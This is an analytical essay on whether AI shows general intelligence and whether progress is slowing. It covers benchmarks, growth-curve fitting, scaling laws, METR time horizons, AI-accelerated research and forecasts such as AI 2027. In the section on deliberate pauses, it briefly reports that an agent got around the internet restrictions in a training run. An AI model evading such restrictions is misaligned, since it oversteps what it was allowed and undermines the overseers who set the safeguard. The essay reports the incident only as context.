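Some researchers think these gaps don't matter. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence, and called the evidence clear. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence."

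Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they use three levels of evidence instead of a single decisive test:

| Level | What it requires | Do current models reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

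They argue that the third level shouldn't be required, since few people reach it and general intelligence doesn't have to exceed the human kind. They answer the objection that chatbots lack some human quality by saying that many qualities we associate with human thought are inessential. They defend the use of accumulating evidence by pointing out that we judge people the same way, deciding that a colleague is intelligent without giving her a definitive test.

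This is a reasonable way to use the word. It also explains how the same generation of models could be called generally intelligent in Nature after scoring 57 percent a few months earlier. Chen and colleagues ask only whether a system has enough of the signs, while Hendrycks and colleagues count how many it has, so a model with no lasting memory can meet the first standard and fail the second. For the same reason, even if every step of the Nature argument is correct, it gives little support to the conclusion that machines will soon show *all* the signs.

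Its critics mostly object to inferring intelligence from performance. Marcus, who also signed the ten-ability definition, argues in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks are often easy to game and that general intelligence has always meant flexibility in the real world. That piece is a longer version of a reply he and two colleagues published in Nature. The preprint of the reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, accepts that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics but denies that this establishes general intelligence.

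An observer can check how flexible a model is, so new evidence could answer the complaint about flexibility. A model that handled months of unfamiliar work would be flexible by any ordinary standard. The claim in the preprint's title is harder to test because, like the objection that chatbots merely predict words, it is about what goes on inside a model. Neither claim rules out any of the signs of intelligence.

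In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci similarly argues that it is wrong to treat a human mind and a language model as two black boxes and compare their outputs. We don't know in detail how human thought works, but he says this doesn't mean we don't know how our own machines work, because engineers built them to predict text. He is right about the training method, but knowing it hasn't let anyone list in advance what a trained model can do, so people have had to test the models to find out.

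Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* argues that AI testing is circular because developers use the same tests to build their systems and to judge them. Where this happens, the scores are very weak evidence of intelligence. The objection is strong for public benchmarks but weaker for private games and unpublished puzzles. It is also weaker for the Turing test, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask anything they liked.

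*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and concludes that the question itself is the bigger problem. That criticism has some merit. In 2023 Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks quoted in The Yale Review, compared ChatGPT to a space alien that had suddenly begun to communicate, and asked what kind of intelligence it had if not the human kind. Ten separate marks at least begin to answer his question, which a yes or no to "Is it AGI?" does not.

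### Definitions that move

Defenders of AI often complain that critics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a constantly moving goalpost, and they wrote their definition partly to stop it from moving. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) puts the complaint in its title. It mentions people who say their dog is more intelligent than ChatGPT. That claim depends on a definition of intelligence that drops some of the usual requirements and is very lenient about others.

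Jones and Bergen may have observed the definition of intelligence changing. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did. They suggest that computers have become so good at logic and numbers that people now regard social skill as hardest for machines to imitate. An interrogator in 2025 would have taken a quick, correct answer to a hard sum as evidence of a machine, though someone in 1950 would have taken it as a sign of intelligence.

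Changing the definition is sometimes justified. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, which showed researchers that chess was a poor test for machines, and they were right to drop it. It is less fair to respond to a success by adding a requirement that nobody would impose on a person. A critic who accepted the five-minute Turing test until a program passed it, and now wants five hours, should be able to explain what the extra time reveals.

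The exams also change as models improve. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that the models could answer, and Google invited the public to submit, by December 15, everyday questions that current models get wrong. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but if "all verifiable signs" means that nobody can find a question the test-taker gets wrong, no machine or human will ever qualify.

Supporters can change the definition as well. Someone who starts with "everything a person can do" and later leaves out physical tasks, lasting memory and reliability makes the prediction much easier to fulfil. Agreeing on the list of abilities before making the forecast prevents either side from changing it later.

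### A machine that looks up its answers

Showing every sign on a fixed list doesn't settle whether a machine is really intelligent. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test by looking up its replies. A huge team would write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, and the machine would store them all. When the interrogator typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that began the same way as the current one and send the next line.

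Such a machine would give sensible answers to everything, but all the intelligence in them would belong to the team that wrote them. Block concluded that behaviour alone can't guarantee intelligence, because it also matters how the behaviour is produced. His example works against any list of signs, because for any test of limited length, one can imagine a table that contains the right response to every possible version of it.

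The table of conversations would be too large to build. If the interrogator has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there are 1,000⁴ possible conversations after four turns, or a trillion. After 27 turns there are 10⁸¹, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So a real program that holds a long conversation on unexpected subjects must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, although this doesn't prove that it thinks.

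A chatbot that has memorised the answers to a public IQ test is a small version of Block's machine. Testers can expose it by asking new questions, but that wouldn't work on the full version, because its table would contain those questions too.

Block's example is a serious objection to the claim that a machine with all the signs of intelligence must be intelligent, but not to the claim that such a machine will exist. Block starts by assuming a machine that passes every test. If someone built it next year, the prediction that machines will show all the verifiable signs of intelligence would have come true, and Block could still deny that the machine was intelligent.

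## Whether the growth curve is slowing

The argument's last premise is that progress will continue at the same pace for a few more years, long enough for machines to show every sign on the list. Critics often reply that growth curves flatten. Most do, but it is hard to predict when from the early part of a curve.

### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

Most projections use one of these formulas, where y is the score and t is the time in years:

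- linear: y = a + b·t
- exponential: y = a·e^(k·t)
- logistic: y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Each year, linear growth adds the same number of points, while exponential growth multiplies the score by the same factor. A logistic curve starts out like an exponential one, rises fastest at time m, when it is halfway to its ceiling L, and then levels off.

Long before m, the term e^(−k(t − m)) is so large that adding 1 to it makes almost no difference. Without the 1, the logistic formula becomes L·e^(k(t − m)), which is an exponential. The logistic curve is 5 percent below this exponential when it has reached 5 percent of its ceiling, and 50 percent below it when it has reached half its ceiling.

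An exponential that doubles at every step compares as follows with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 100:

| Step | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 |

Up to step 3, the curves differ by at most 7 percent, so a test with a 10 percent error couldn't distinguish them. More measurements in that stretch would help little because they would fit both curves. Measurements become useful later, once growth has begun to slow.

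### Google's score, extended

Google's absolute IQ on the Liu-Shi scale was 26.5 in 2014 and 47.28 in 2016. The eighteen-year-olds scored 97, and when Google should have caught up with them depends on the choice of growth curve.

With linear growth of 10.39 points a year, Google needs 70.5 / 10.39 = 6.8 years from 2014, so it arrives in late 2020.

If growth is exponential, the score multiplies by 47.28 / 26.5 = 1.784 every two years, so k = ln(1.784) / 2 = 0.289. The score would then reach 97 in ln(97 / 26.5) / 0.289 = 4.5 years, or by mid-2018.

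For a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, y / (100 − y) grows exponentially, where y is the score. This ratio rose from 0.361 to 0.897 in two years, a factor of 2.49. At that rate, it would take 9.9 years from the first score, until around 2024, to reach 97 / 3 = 32.3, which corresponds to a score of 97.

The ceiling could also be lower than the adult score. Liu and colleagues thought that machines might never pass the human level, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60 fits the two scores as well as the other curves do:

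| Curve | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Reaches 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 26.5 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 84.4 | mid-2018 |
| Linear | 26.5 | 47.3 | 57.7 | 68.1 | late 2020 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 26.5 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 69.0 | around 2024 |
| Logistic, ceiling 60 | 26.5 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 56.8 | never |

Two data points aren't enough to tell which of these curves is right. Another test in 2017 might have ruled out the exponential curve or the logistic curve with the low ceiling, but the linear curve and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 are still only a point apart in 2018. If the scoring changed between the two tests, the change could easily have moved Google's score by more than a point.

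The exponential has a further problem. Less than six weeks after reaching 97, it passes 100, which is the highest score on the scale.

### When only the score flattens

Any score with a maximum must eventually flatten, even if the ability it measures keeps growing. Suppose a model's capability, as defined in the ECI formula, rises by one unit a year. If the model scores 50 percent in the fourth year on a benchmark with a slope of 1, its scores for years one through seven would be 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. The score rises 23 points in the fourth year and only 7 in the seventh, although capability grows by the same amount in both.

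The flattening of scores near 150 on Tracking AI's public test is therefore not evidence that AI is slowing down. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that a harder replacement test does not continue the old trend.

Researchers need a measure without a maximum, such as the ECI or METR's time horizon, to find out whether ability itself is flattening. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had argued that any levelling off was far in the future, but on the fitted curve, growth had already peaked on June 6, 2025.

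A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when growth peaks, so after June 2025 the horizon could only double once more. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 214 minutes, and twice that is about seven hours. Newer models soon exceeded this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives these figures for the best models of each year (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*):

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
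|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The logistic curve had seemed to fit the older data far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so that a twofold error counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon itself, so the few strongest models dominated the result. They admit the comparison isn't fair, and they meant to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile rather than to make their own.

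### How several S-curves make a straight line

Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting explanation, in which AI progress comes from several technologies that each follow their own S-curve. Suppose that a technology adds 2, 8, 10, 8 and 2 points over five years, and that a new one appears every three years:

| Year | Scripted assistants | Language models | Models trained to reason | Total gain |
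|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | | | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | | | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | | 10 |
| 6 | | 10 | | 10 |
| 7 | | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 9 | | | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | | | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | | | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are made up, since voice assistants and chatbots don't share a scale, but the order of events is real. Language models came after scripted assistants and improved as developers used bigger networks and more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the models trained to reason. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which they give the model problems with checkable answers and strengthen whatever led to a correct one.

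The total in the table can't be used to predict a slowdown, because that depends on whether a fourth technology is on the way. Scripted assistants were finished by year 5, but total growth did not slow then. It slowed after year 9, following seven years of perfectly steady growth.

Ge and colleagues multiply the technologies' effects instead of adding them, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. In the two curves they fitted to METR's data, growth in the basic language models peaked in November 2024, and growth in reasoning was projected to peak in June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

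METR's chart can't show whether growth is slowing, because METR doesn't trust its own horizon estimates above 16 hours. The ECI is more useful here because it rises by about 5 points each time the horizon doubles, so if the horizon had stopped growing, the index should have almost stopped too. But GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, in line with the trend since 2024. This is only one model, released soon after the predicted turning point, so its score is evidence against an abrupt stop but not against a gradual slowdown.

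### What more compute buys

Developers have improved their models partly by using more compute to train them. A scaling law describes what they get in return. As compute grows, a model's error in predicting the next word falls very regularly, but each equal cut in the error requires a multiple of the compute. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much. As a formula:

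error = c × compute^(−b), where b = ln 2 / ln 1,000,000 ≈ 0.05

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11 percent. Each halving of the error takes about a million times the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, a millionfold increase takes about nine years. If a training run costs $100 million, one with a million times the compute would cost $100 trillion at the same prices, about what the whole world produces in a year.

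Ord calls this a pretty bad scaling relationship. His conclusion depends on the unit, though, because a small drop in prediction error can go with a large gain in what a model can do. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. Ten times the compute is then worth 6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15 points:

| Measure | Effect of ten times the compute |
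|---|---|
| Prediction error | 11% lower |
| ECI | about 15 points higher |
| METR time horizon | about 8 times as long |

The last row uses 5 ECI points per doubling, so 15 points make three doublings. People who find the scaling laws discouraging and people who find them encouraging can be describing the same results. On either view, steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying, so the dispute is about how long that can continue.

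### Chips, power, money and data

Better algorithms also help, because they let a model reach the same level with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level falls to a third each year. Their numbers then imply the following growth in the ECI:

- from more training compute: 6.5 × ln 4.5 ≈ 10 points a year
- from better algorithms: 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7 points a year

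The total of 17 points a year is fairly close to the actual 14 for such a rough calculation. If training compute stopped growing, progress would roughly halve, to about 7 points a year. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and some improvements only help very large models.

Compute can't keep growing at this rate forever. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the compute in the largest training runs, so the largest runs take a growing share of the chips. Developers have some room left, since OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. Chips also need electricity and buildings, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

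Money is another limit. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Clark discusses the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's prediction that compute could become at least ten times as expensive because AI systems will use so much of it.

More chips wouldn't solve a shortage of data. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise, which in many cases nobody has recorded. It also argues that simulations may not fill the gap, since an AI can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand. This would limit progress in medicine or management much more than in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

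### Ord's forecast

Ord expects the slowdown to become noticeable from 2027. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he explains that developers started with very little reinforcement learning, so they could multiply it many times without greatly increasing the total cost. Ord thought there was room for roughly another tenfold increase before reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, the initial training on text. A further tenfold increase was possible because OpenAI had already trained one model, GPT-4.5, with about ten times the usual pretraining compute. After that, every increase would be very expensive.

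He expects scaling to matter perhaps half as much as before, but he doesn't predict that progress will stop, and he allows that someone may find a new method to scale. He also warns that METR's time horizons could keep rising because developers let their models compute for longer on each task. Such a gain is real, but it makes each use more expensive, and the chart doesn't show that cost.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies to Ord using his own kind of reasoning. It assumes that spending on AI stays at a fixed share of the economy. Even then, algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, which together multiply effective compute by 4.2 a year, or by ten every 1.6 years. The reply predicts immense growth in capabilities as a result.

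At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase, that comes to about 9 points a year. This is fast, but a third slower than the 14 points a year since 2024. Even this reply is compatible with the slowdown Ord expects.

### How AI does on real research tasks

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. His best evidence comes from OpenAI, which in September 2026 published how often its models completed its own researchers' tasks without help. According to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from January to July the models succeeded only 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the whole period. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 percent of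 the time on three-hour coding tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November essay by Naam, provides newer data. After correcting for vague requests and faulty tools, he arrives at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google. The figures expected from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

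Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would shrink the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold.

A gap of any size also doesn't show that progress is slowing, because both lines can rise at the same rate if real work is always ten times as hard as the benchmark. The lack of growth from January to July is better evidence for Naam's view. But OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the models, and they probably choose harder ones as the models improve. The success rate could then stay flat even while the models got better.

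Naam expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. He argues mainly against the idea of a sudden explosion of intelligence, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

People have announced a slowdown several times before. In late 2024, AI researchers argued about whether pretraining was no longer producing gains. Ge and colleagues recall that many people believed capabilities were levelling off, until training for reasoning started a second wave of improvement.

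After that, some critics expected the second wave to be short. *A Bear Case* predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond subjects where answers are easy to check. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* pointed out that GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 were mostly flat. The top score on that test has since passed 90 percent.

GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called it uneventful. Early in 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin published an explanation of the renewed pessimism. A few months later, he said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the explanation might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

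This record is a good reason to distrust a claim of slowdown that relies on one disappointing model or one flat benchmark. The next such claim could still be right, though. Each time so far, a new method or a much better model arrived before the old approach ran out, and that may not happen next time.

The pessimists were also right that progress is fastest where answers are easy to check. Naam, Ord, and Cunningham and colleagues all agree with *A Bear Case* on this. The economist Robin Hanson makes the same point in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, and he sees little effect of AI on most jobs outside mathematics and coding. People may disagree about whether AI is slowing down partly because they are looking at different subjects.

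### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could also speed up if AI helps researchers build better AI. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written before such systems existed, argued that this feedback could be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback. They ask whether it could sustain an acceleration by itself, with no growth in researchers or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if:

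(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI gain from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The ECI gain from better algorithms is 6.5, the same as for compute. Each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent.

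The estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave engineers no clear benefit in early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a gain of 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 percent per point.

At 9 percent, each round of improvement produces another about 0.6 times as large. The rounds add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 times the original improvement, so the feedback amplifies progress by a limited amount. At 15 percent, each round would be as large as the last, and the total would grow without limit.

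The 9 percent average is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the benefit was growing over the period it covers, so the latest models may add more than that. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. Naam thinks it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than twice as strong would be enough. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to be confident about how close the threshold is.

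Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. If that process comes to need almost no compute, the total falls from 100 to about 50, so efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think the acceleration might be narrow, with great progress on tasks with checkable results, such as coding, and little on other tasks.

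Companies could also run many copies of an AI researcher at once. The evidence Naam describes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* suggests that more copies solve many problems faster, but the benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including unreleased models' scores, and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

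Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

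Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

Critics have proposed other explanations. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that Garicano and Imas attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Hanson mentions a one-time jump and the possibility that Anthropic tuned its models to the index. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's result unsurprising but concedes that someone looking only at released models can argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump.

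The evidence for slowing comes mainly from OpenAI's records and the evidence for acceleration mainly from Anthropic's, and outsiders can't fully check either set. The public ECI, which covers all the leading companies, shows neither slowing nor acceleration, so the most reasonable reading of the evidence up to autumn 2026 is that the pace has been steady.

### Pauses by choice

Companies can also slow progress on purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September an agent got around the internet restrictions in a training run, and Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models. Anthropic stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

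On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole AI industry to slow down, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. More than a thousand employees of AI companies also asked the US government to help pace the technology.

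A short pause hardly affects the curve. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of growth is about half a point, which is less than the margin of error for a single model. A six-month pause across the industry would mean about 7 points less growth, which would show clearly. It would delay new capabilities, but it wouldn't mean the technology had reached a limit, and growth could resume at the old rate afterwards.

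### How to recognise a real slowdown

A fall in the ECI's growth from 14 to 7 points a year would be good evidence that ability itself was levelling off. After six months, the best model would be 3.5 points below the old trend, which could still be measurement error. After a year, it would be 7 points below, which would be hard to explain that way. The comparison should use the date each model finished training, because companies can hold back a finished model for months.

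Researchers should also compare models at a fixed cost per task. If scores rise only when developers spend more on each task, progress is slower than it appears from the top scores.

METR needs longer tasks before its chart can show a slowdown. Any slowdown should also appear under more than one statistical method before anyone relies on it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that a different statistical model predicts success on the tasks better than METR's standard approach.

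The records of real work at OpenAI and Google would be much more informative if the companies gave every new model the same set of old tasks and kept those tasks out of the training data. If success rates then stayed flat, it couldn't be because researchers had started asking for harder things.

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With these figures, outsiders could see a slowdown coming before it appeared in the scores. If companies kept spending more on research while their algorithms improved more slowly, and AI's contribution didn't make up the difference, the growth curve would probably flatten soon.

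## Forecasts of human-level machines within a few years

If AI has been improving at a steady pace, people will naturally try to calculate when it will reach the human level. Researchers were already predicting dates in the 1960s, with far less evidence.

### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's eight

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". He could point to the Logic Theorist, a program he built with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw in the 1950s, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. But Simon and Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that took 39. In 1985, when Simon's twenty years ended, no machine could do the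 work of an ordinary secretary.

In a 1970 Life magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach reported a shorter deadline. He quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell jokes. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so the prediction is poor evidence of what he believed. Darrach also wrote, in the same disputed article, that other researchers expected it to take fifteen years.

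Two failed forecasts don't show that the next one will fail. Simon had a few programs and no measured growth rate, while today's forecasters have years of results on common scales. But like the earlier forecasters, they reason from success at some tasks to success at all of them.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that step in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He saw quick success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns in game playing, translation and problem solving. He compared the optimists to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. The man is closer, but his method stops working at the top of the tree. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

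SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks and move them on request. Dreyfus argued that it worked because Winograd could list every fact that mattered on the table, which nobody can do for everyday life. Adding more blocks would therefore not have prepared the program for everyday situations.

Dreyfus was less reliable about what particular programs could do. He made fun of the chess programs of 1965, and two years later he lost to a program called Mac Hack. Computers went on to beat the best human players. But he was right on his main point, that chess wouldn't lead to general intelligence.

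His objection is weaker against chatbots, because their progress has spread to many kinds of task. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, scores rose for seven of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues graded. Gains this broad may come from an approach that can reach human-level intelligence. But the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. For an ability like that, the objection is as strong as it was in 1965, because gains in other abilities don't show when AI will acquire it.

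The objection also gives us no way to tell in advance which first steps won't lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted only 12 seconds, but it was a step towards flying across the Atlantic.

### From preschooler to AI researcher

I think the strongest modern version of the extrapolation is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. His argument runs like this:

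1. GPT-2 was about as capable as a preschooler in 2019, and GPT-4 was about as capable as a smart high-schooler in 2023.
2. Most of that jump came from effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by improvements in algorithms. It grew by very roughly five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold.
3. Computing power and algorithms were each improving about threefold a year, so effective compute would grow by a similar factor between 2023 and 2027.
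4. Developers would also "unhobble" the models by giving them tools, time to think and the ability to work on long projects.

By this reasoning, machines would make another jump in 2027 as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler, which would take them from the level of a high-schooler to that of an expert.

Aschenbrenner's predictions about inputs have held up fairly well. The growth rates Cunningham and colleagues cite for training compute and algorithms multiply to about 13.5-fold a year, or about 33,000-fold over four years, which is within the range he gave. The fourth step has held up best. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the essays came out, and agents followed.

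The forecast still has a year to run, and its conclusion doesn't follow from the inputs alone. The comparison with school ages is misleading because a child who reaches high school has kept all the abilities of a preschooler, while GPT-4 could pass law exams but couldn't remember a conversation from the day before. The scale also has no fixed unit, so a second 100,000-fold increase in compute may not add as many school years as the first, and "AI researcher" isn't a school year.

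### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is easier to check because the group included many numbers that people could test later. It tells the story of a fictional company that automates coding in early 2027 and builds a superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group started writing.

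The AI Futures Project ran the first test itself. For each number in its AI 2027 scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of change with the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Across all categories, progress was roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace.

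That figure depends on several choices. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 percent, but seven concern compute, so the group averaged by category instead. Progress on METR's time horizon was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, because the graph the group originally shared contained an error.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. At 75 percent, the automation of coding moves from the start of 2027 to the middle of the year:

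2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 ≈ 2027.6

At 60 percent, it moves to early 2028.

The rise from 65 to about 75 percent may partly result from how the predictions were graded. For the second test, the group dropped its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, and SWE-bench was one of the areas where progress had fallen furthest behind the forecast. The group also found that the story was clearly wrong in predicting that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

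A bigger problem is that the grades so far cover only the slow part of the story. They can't confirm the hardest part, in which its AI systems take over the research in 2027 and progress becomes much faster.

### Most forecasters were too slow

More cautious forecasts were mostly less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were among those who most underestimated the pace of progress. Experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies expected progress to be a little faster than it was. By his rule of thumb, what a company leader expected in six months took six to 18 months.

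Todd includes his own forecasting errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent in September 2026. He attributes the error partly to assuming a rate of progress between the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one after it.

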